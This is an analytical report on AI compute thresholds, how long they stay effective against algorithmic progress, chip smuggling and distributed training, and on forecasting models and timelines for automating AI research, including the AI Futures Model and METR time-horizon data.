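Power, chips and money could each slow the growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated that the leading machine in 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of electricity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expects to pass 10 in 2027. Nine gigawatts is still an enormous amount for a single machine, but developers plan to have more than that in total. Chip supply is also under strain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of the world's output of advanced processors, memory and packaging goes into AI chips.

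Money looks like the tightest limit on compute. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Capital spending at the five largest cloud and internet companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's, and quadrupling it every year would require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double annually. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible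 only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, growth in the leading developers' compute will slow within a few years. It would still continue, because chips keep improving and even a constant budget adds to the stock.

A slowdown of this kind would concentrate the chance of a breakthrough in the years before it. Suppose the effective compute a dangerous capability requires is unknown, and equally likely to lie in any of the next ten tenfold increases. The chance of reaching it in a given year is then proportional to the number of tenfold steps taken that year. If training compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3×, effective compute grows 12×, or slightly more than one step, and the yearly chance is about 11%. After the slowdown, a constant budget might buy 1.4× as much compute each year as the year before. With algorithms still improving 3×, the yearly chance would fall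 to about 6%. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 1.5×, because researchers had less compute for experiments, it would fall to about 3%.

The chance of a breakthrough would therefore be 43% over the four fast years and 13 to 25% over the next four. Under these assumptions, a measure that worked only until about 2030 would still cover a large part of the danger. However, the ten steps are invented, and the argument fails if the breakthrough requires an idea that extra compute doesn't bring nearer. It also fails if AI speeds up research or the economy enough to prevent the slowdown, a possibility that matters in most models that forecast capabilities from compute.

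### How long a threshold lasts

A compute threshold stops working when someone whom no regulator monitors can train the dangerous model. Let R be the compute that the capability needs today, divided by the compute such an actor can assemble. Better algorithms reduce the need by a factor g each year, and the actor's own compute grows by a factor h. After t years, the ratio has shrunk to R / (g × h)^t. The threshold fails when this reaches 1, which gives

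threshold life in years = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times the compute an unmonitored actor has. Then h is 1 if the actor never acquires more chips, about 1.4 if it spends the same amount each year on better chips, and about 2.6 if its hidden chips stay a constant share of the world's growing stock.

| Algorithmic progress per year (g) | h = 1 | h = 1.4 | h = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
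| 3× | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 10× | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |

Controlling chips keeps the threshold working for much longer when algorithms improve slowly. Preventing the hidden stock of chips from growing with the rest of the world's adds almost three years if algorithms improve 3× a year, but only about four months if they improve 60× a year.

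Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires, so any estimate of R is uncertain. But errors in R have a limited effect, because the time a threshold keeps working depends on the logarithm of R. If the actor has ten times as many chips as the regulator believes, the threshold stops working 2.1 years earlier at g = 3, one year earlier at g = 10 and about seven months earlier at g = 60.

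Algorithmic progress is also less steady than the formula implies. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the average rate of 3× a year, a reduction that large would take almost two years. Another such invention could shorten the time a threshold remains useful by the same amount before regulators noticed.

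### Why estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3 to 60

The published rates differ partly because they measure different things. The factor of 3 describes how much less compute later language models needed to predict text as well as earlier ones. Predicting text is a narrow measure of ability that largely misses what developers now do after the initial training, such as rewarding a model for solving problems correctly.

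Scher's factors of 16 and 60 come from how much less compute later models needed to match the benchmark scores that frontier models had already reached. They include everything that helps a follower catch up, such as better data and training on the outputs of stronger models. A small developer can use all of these, so the factors are closer to the rate at which a compute threshold becomes less effective. They may be too high, because developers may tune their models to the benchmarks and because a strict international limit would leave no new frontier models to learn from. They also rest on only a few models over a few years, which is why the method of averaging makes such a large difference.

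*The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an Epoch AI study that found a 13-fold fall in the price of having a model answer a question from a graduate-level science test. The study uses models that score at least 81.25% on the test. That price depends on chip costs, model size and competition between sellers, so the figure should not go into the threshold formula as g.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone measured the same thing, because many improvements work better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of a design that splits a model into specialised parts and uses only some of them at a time. With made-up numbers, this design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. In that case g has no single value,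 because comparing old and new methods gives a high rate at the frontier and a low one on a small cluster.

Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone, and concludes that scale makes little difference to the answer. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, at close to the scale where they will use the new methods. But for the owner of a small hidden cluster, improvements that depend on scale contribute less and less as the compute needed for a capability falls towards what the cluster can supply.

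Suppose g is 10 while the compute needed falls by its first factor of ten, 3 during the second factor of ten, and 1.5 during the third. With R = 1,000 and no growth in the actor's compute, the threshold would last 8.8 years, compared with 3.0 if g stayed at 10. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly g declines at small scale for the capabilities that matter. But a regulator who applies a frontier rate all the way down to a handful of chips will probably predict that the threshold will fail sooner than it does.

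### Whether limits on compute slow research

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a limit on compute might also reduce g. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 innovations used in the initial training of two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations could still have been developed under a given cap.

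About half of the innovations would have been possible even under very strict caps on compute. One such cap restricts total operations to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and another restricts researchers to eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, so a cap on chips and a cap on operations block different kinds of work.

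Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The count does not quite establish this, since half of the innovations need not account for half of the gains. If all 36 contributed equally and independently, blocking half of them would halve ln g and double the life of a threshold with h = 1. At g = 3 and R = 1,000, the threshold would last 12.6 years instead of 6.3. But Barnett expects the count to overstate the effect of caps, because researchers would adapt by running smaller experiments or running their hardware for longer.

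Other limitations may instead lead the study to understate how much compute innovations need. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work that shows a method still works at scale. The study also omits closed developers' secret methods and everything that happens after initial training. The compute used per innovation, where measurable, grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps near that level could start to slow research. Barnett therefore recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

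### The limits in MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement between the United States, China and as many other countries as possible that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The agreement would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

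These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would cover new models trained with about as much compute as some that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because they expect that setting a limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

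The limit on cluster size leaves some room for cheating. At the rate given earlier, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so an unmonitored cluster could break the lower limit within two weeks and the upper limit in about two years. If a dangerous model took 10^27 FLOP to train today (an invented figure), the cluster could do about 1/2,000 of that in a year. The limit on cluster size would then keep working for 6.9 years at g = 3, 3.3 years at g = 10 and 1.9 years at g = 60.

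The countries could change the limits during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in changing the limits so that changes can happen quickly, but they do not rely on lowering the limits indefinitely. If the limits had to fall by a factor of 3 each year, a cluster limit of 16 chips would drop to about five after one year and below one after two and a half. It would drop below one chip in 14 months at 10× a year, and in about eight months at 60×. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is practical and consider morally undesirable.

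The agreement therefore also restricts research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. These restrictions are meant to keep g near 1. If they got g down to 1.2, a threshold with R = 1,000 and h = 1 would last 38 years. No government has restricted AI research in this way, so there is no evidence that such a low rate is achievable.

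### Ways around a limit on training

Distributed training lets an actor combine chips at many sites. Barnett cites DiLoCo, a method that reduces the communication needed between sites, and INTELLECT-1, a model trained with techniques of this kind. One hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a week if they lost no time to communication. This would cut R by a factor of 100 and shorten the time a threshold keeps working by 4.2 years at g = 3, or two years at g = 10. In practice, some time would be lost to communication, so the effect would be smaller.

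Splitting up a training run also makes it harder to detect. Ansari describes software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity with 95% accuracy, but only where the owners cooperate. Its accuracy falls when the work is spread over several cloud providers. If one provider turns a customer away, the customer can also divide the job among others.

Running a finished model for longer can substitute for some training, and the hardware needed to do this is spreading quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as raw computing power, which rose 2.6×. Newer chips have better memory and faster connections, which a count of operations per second doesn't include. If running a model longer had the same effect as ten times as much training compute, it would shorten the time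 the threshold keeps working as much as a tenfold error in R would. But the extra computation has to be repeated for every task, which limits how widely someone with a few chips could use this method.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets followers benefit from the leaders' compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones. This should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts it roughly in half, to about 6.5 months. If each month of lead corresponds to the same proportional difference in compute, distillation has helped Chinese developers as much as a fourfold increase in their training compute would have.

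### How soon open models catch up

An open release defeats a training threshold, so the lag of open models behind closed ones also limits how long the threshold is useful. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

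That is shorter than the shortest threshold life in the table above, 1.4 years. If developers keep publishing as they do now, an open release would probably end the window for capabilities like these well before anyone could train an equivalent model on a small hidden cluster. A government worried about a cyber capability that has just appeared in a closed model should plan for a window of about half a year.

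However, the lag reflects the choices of well-equipped companies that publish their models, and does not measure what small actors can do. It could grow much longer if a law, or a decision by two or three companies, stopped the publication of their best models. The estimate also covers only cyber capabilities, and other skills may spread faster or more slowly.

### Chips that nobody monitors

A hidden cluster needs chips, and the scale of smuggling shows how many can escape control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that left legal channels according to indictments and press investigations, and the other multiplies the number of sellers on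 the Chinese grey market by their likely sales. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance, because both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. The first assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a central guess of 25% that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged schemes account for almost nine-tenths of the recorded chips, so discovering one more of that size would change the estimate considerably. Trade figures give some independent support. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

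Even a small part of the smuggled stock would be enough to defeat strict limits. One per cent of it, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^24 FLOP in under two days.

Legal sales can move chips to China faster than smuggling does. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the United States approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 individual chips smuggled. Many of the approved chips had not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping some of the approved models.

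China's own production adds less. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei could still produce more compute than it does now. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5× a year, 1% of it in 2028 would be at least 1.5 times Huawei's 2026 output.

A shortage of chips no longer keeps a rival state below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries. That is 175 times as many as a one-week run of 10^25 FLOP needs. A threshold can restrain a country with so many chips only if its government agrees to it. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause without China would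 gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

### Why a threshold might last longer

Better algorithms let a small actor reach last year's frontier, but they also help the largest developers, who have far more chips. If both use the same methods, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute keeps that advantage however fast algorithms improve. This lead matters for harms that stronger systems can prevent. For example, a developer that acquires a hacking ability three years before criminals do can use that time to find and repair the flaws that the ability exposes.

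Scher and colleagues answer that attackers may still act before defenders have repaired everything, and that for some weapons, perhaps biological ones, defence may never catch up. Their agreement would also shrink the large developers' lead, because it would stop the frontier from advancing while small actors continue to improve. The advantage of scale is therefore a good argument for thresholds that slow the spread of a capability while society prepares, but a weak one when a single use of that capability would be catastrophic.

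Regulators can also revise a limit, but the direction depends on its purpose. A limit meant to keep a given capability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to pick out the few most advanced developers has to rise as training runs grow. Ansari notes a recommendation to raise the EU's limit from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which makes sense for picking out the most advanced developers but would defeat the purpose of keeping a capability out of reach. The AI Act allows changes to the limit but contains no formula for making them.

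How often regulators would have to change a limit also depends on g. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year. With yearly reviews and g = 3, a limit that should be falling would be too high by a factor of 3 just before each review, and a cautious regulator could allow for this by setting it lower at the start. At g = 60, it would be too high by a factor of 60. To keep the error within a factor of 3, regulators would need to set a new limit about every six months at g = 10 and about every three months at g = 60.

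## Models that forecast when AI reaches key capabilities

A compute threshold would probably fail sooner if AI did the research, because algorithms would improve faster. A threshold with R = 1,000 and h = 1 lasts three years at a steady g = 10. If AI tripled the speed of progress after the first year, the remaining two years of progress would take eight months, and the threshold would fail after 20 months instead of 36.

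Many estimates of when AI governance choices become irreversible therefore depend on when AI can automate AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints a letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. The signers saw a real risk that automated research would speed up AI progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing that progress.

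### Why the milestone is only a proxy

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz distinguishes several dates that "timelines" can refer to, including when an AI with certain abilities exists, when humans drop out of AI research, and when the point of no return arrives. An AI with those abilities may exist before humans drop out of AI research, and an AI that can do AI research does not by itself end a government's power to act.

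A window can close before the milestone, for example if someone publishes a dangerous model or if AI companies become too influential to restrain. It can also close later, because automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and a government that knew where the chips were could limit what they did. How long that would help depends on how much automation speeds up progress, which forecasters dispute. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, eight experts and ten people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that progress would accelerate more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. METR ran the study partly to find where such people disagree.

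The proxy works best for research restrictions like Barnett's, which fail roughly when AI can replace the researchers. It works less well for a ban on publishing model weights, which has to be in force before anyone publishes a dangerous model, whether or not that model can do research.

### How the AI Futures Model works

Older forecasts compared computers with the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, allowed for algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Davidson later added the effect of AI automating research. His model first gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms its median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

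The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, starts its forecasts from what AI systems can already do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's model of a leading AI company. The model takes projections of the company's computing power and human workforce as its main inputs, then repeats a loop.

1. Human engineers and AI systems write the code for experiments, which run on a limited supply of chips.
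2. The experiments lead to better software. How much better depends on "research taste", which is skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.
3. Better software, combined with more training compute, raises effective compute.
4. Higher effective compute produces AI that can do more of the coding and has better research taste, which speeds up the next round.

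The loop slows down because improvements become harder to find and because faster coding helps less once the company is short of chips for experiments.

The loop passes several milestones. A leading AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, an Automated Coder could use 5% of the company's compute to do as much as all its human coders working without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the best human AI researchers, which also requires excellent research taste. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls its method for estimating general ability from research ability very rough, so the forecast date for this last milestone is less reliable than the others even if the rest of the model is right.

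Once the research no longer needs humans, its progress depends largely on whether each doubling of its speed takes more or less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% longer than the last, ten doublings take 13 years. If each takes only 70% as long as the last, ten take less than 20 months. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, and counting only improvements in research taste, doublings became longer in the median case. They became shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they shortened at least as quickly as in the 70% example. These figures leave out growth in the company's compute, which would speed up the research.

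Only some of the parameters come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The group has used three kinds of evidence to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs: the length of tasks that AI can complete, how much it helps programmers, and the revenue it earns.

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people four hours.

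METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3× a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 revision, they have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, or grown roughly 10× a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examines, including METR's. The speedup apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

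This pace had increased by November 2026, even though *METR Time Horizons* had forecast, with good reason, that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. In 2024 companies had begun greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks successfully. Because it started from a small share of their compute, they could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips, but only until it made up a large share.

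Forecasters can extrapolate the trend to a date only if they know how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In December 2025 Kokotajlo could not say whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years is a 1,200-fold increase, or about ten doublings. Those would take 3.4 years if time horizons doubled every 4 months and six years if they doubled every 7 months.

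The shape of the trend is also in doubt. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some point, so the doublings should get faster. The AI Futures Project builds this speedup into its model, but nobody knows how large it will be. When Kokotajlo replaced the speedup with steady doubling in December 2025 and left his other parameters alone, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With steady doubling every 4 months, the forecast was 2030.

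The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results can be checked easily and with few resources than on METR's tasks. It also estimates that the horizon on a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks is a half to a third as long as on METR's. At a 4-month doubling time, a 20-fold increase takes about 17 months. Someone who uses the longer horizon to measure how well AI handles ordinary programming will therefore expect the Automated Coder far too soon.

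METR is also running out of suitable tasks. Once a model can complete nearly all of them, few are left to show where its success rate falls to half, so the estimate of its time horizon becomes imprecise. Adding longer tasks helps for a while, but people have to complete them too, and each attempt at a six-month task costs six months' pay. METR added some longer tasks in its 2026 revision, but Kokotajlo feared that by 2027 it would have more or less given up, just when the measurements could show whether time horizons were heading towards infinity.

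### Extrapolating coding uplift

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1× means no help at all, so forecasters extrapolate the amount above 1. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, presented this as the best simple way to forecast the Automated Coder. It needs only today's uplift, the time in which uplift minus one doubles, and the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide:

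months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20×. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the target would be reached in May 2028. Other values give the following numbers of months.

| Current uplift | Doubling in 3.5 months, target 20× | Doubling in 5 months, target 20× | Doubling in 5 months, target 32× |
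|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | 31 | 44 | 48 |
| 2× | 15 | 21 | 25 |
| 4× | 9 | 13 | 17 |

All these values come from the August update. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04× as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4× in April 2026, and 32× is the median target in the full AI Futures Model.

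The arrival date depends much more on the starting value than on the target. Raising the target from 20× to 32× delays arrival by less than four months, while changing the starting value from 1.04× to 4× moves it by two and a half years. Both starting values come from studies of programmers.

The doubling time rests mainly on two surveys at Anthropic. Employees reported an uplift of 1.25× in September 2025 and 4× seven months later. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which would mean doubling about every two months. The later survey concerned a model that was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

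The surveys are not strictly comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Employees probably also overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is still right and the forecast is only five months too early. A bias that grows as employees become more enthusiastic distorts the forecast more, because it makes the trend look steeper than it is.

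The simple model leaves out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the full model, uplift minus one doubles faster as AI approaches the point where it can do all the coding, and automated research speeds up the growth of effective compute. This helps explain why Kokotajlo's overall median in August was November 2027, half a year earlier than the simple model's estimate.

### Revenue, and the agreement between methods

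Customers pay for AI because it is useful, so revenue is another indicator of capability. The AI Futures Project relates the leading developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group then guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

Nobody knows that amount. The group's median estimate is that revenue now grows 5 to 7× a year, so guessing the amount ten times too low makes the forecast 14 to 17 months too early. Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to ability, such as changes in profit margins and in the share of its chips a company uses to serve customers.

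Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. But he chose the parameters for all of them, and the authors admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift values. The three methods also share the same projections of compute and human labour, so an unexpected shortage of chips would make them all wrong in the same direction.

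### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa built a smaller alternative in about 15 hours, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has eight. It consists of two equations:

rate of increase of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1.

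In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. Human labour becomes twice as productive when AI can do half the tasks, and a hundred times as productive when it can do 99%. Research speeds up much less because it also needs compute. With Kwa's range for α, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5 if compute stays the same. The exponent β makes each improvement harder than the last.

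In the second equation, automation rises as effective compute grows, and the parameter v sets how quickly. Kwa bases his range for v on other models and on asking around. Effective compute initially grows about 13× a year, because compute grows 2.6× and software improves 5×. If that rate held, the time from 50% to 99% automation would vary by almost five years across his range for v, from 2.7 years at the fast end to 7.5 years at the slow end, with about five years in the middle.

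Kwa's median for more than 99% automation is late 2032. Several of his assumptions push that date later: AI never automates all of the research, it never develops superhuman research taste, and the growth of time horizons is not a factor. Even so, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond his equations, which do not include research taste.

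Kwa's main criticism of the AI Futures Model concerns the parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing this value could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it well, because time horizons are too poorly defined. The AI Futures Project listed much the same weakness in August, when it gave coding uplift the most weight, so the criticism applies most strongly to the earlier forecasts. Both models forecast automation within about a decade, but this agreement is only weak evidence for either, because Kwa borrowed many of his values from existing models.

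### How the forecasts changed

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030, although the model he used gave December 2028. They later gave these medians for the Automated Coder:

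| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In December 2025 the new model gave dates three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's parameters, the difference was five years, about two of which came from giving automation a smaller effect before the superhuman coder. The old model rested on the false assumption that software improvements would never get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and labour added about a year, counting the compute needed for experiments added another, and new parameter estimates added a third. Most of the change came from better modelling rather than from events. Errors in such a model can evidently shift its dates by several years, which is longer than most lead times.

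By April 2026 the dates had moved more than a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. At one doubling every 4 months, that cut alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

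In August the group introduced the uplift and revenue methods, and the medians moved forward by about another half a year. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast at that point, had a median of January 2029. The three forecasters disagreed much more about late arrival than about early arrival. They gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 (Kokotajlo and Halstead) or June 2027 (Lifland), and a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2050 (Halstead) or October 2070 (Lifland). A government that thinks acting too late would do far more harm than acting too early should plan around the 10% dates, which differ by only five months.

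The November update was the largest change since December. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Before the update, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of a METR study of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Under the August model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's parameters.

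They used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth of research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
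| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can cause runaway progress | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These six estimates are not fully independent, because most of them draw on reports from Anthropic or on the METR study. The last one also treats the 1.7× as certain, which METR did not. Suppose the model was right to give such an acceleration a 4% chance, and that METR would definitely have detected a real one. If METR had a 5% chance of reporting an acceleration when there was none, the chance that the reported one was real would be 45%. If METR had a 1% chance of that mistake, it would be 81%. Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong and should have given the acceleration a higher chance. They may be right, but they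 looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion, so they are filtering simulations from a model they have not yet repaired.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects mainly to the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings cannot show whether a superb AI researcher could quickly build a system that also outperforms the best lawyers or biologists. Building such a system might require data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that extra compute for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the group has gone somewhat too far and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

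The objection about the last step is reasonable, and it affects some measures more than others. Restrictions on research would fail once AI could replace the researchers, even if it remained mediocre at law. But a government preparing for AI that can do almost any office job could have considerably more time than the November forecast implies.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* makes many specific predictions, so its authors can compare the scenario's pace with that of real events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, further data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them.

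The scenario puts full automation of coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. Paces from 90% down to 70% give dates from March to October 2027. This calculation assumes that the rest of the scenario would stretch by the same factor, including the feedback from automated research, which had hardly begun by the time of the first comparison.

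An average can also obscure the most important measure. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the authors' own February estimate put uplift from AI at only 17% of what they had predicted. The 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and one of the authors replied that it had since overtaken the scenario.

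In November the same group estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The February and November figures measure slightly different things, but the reversal in nine months is still remarkable. Either AI began to help researchers much more during that time or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

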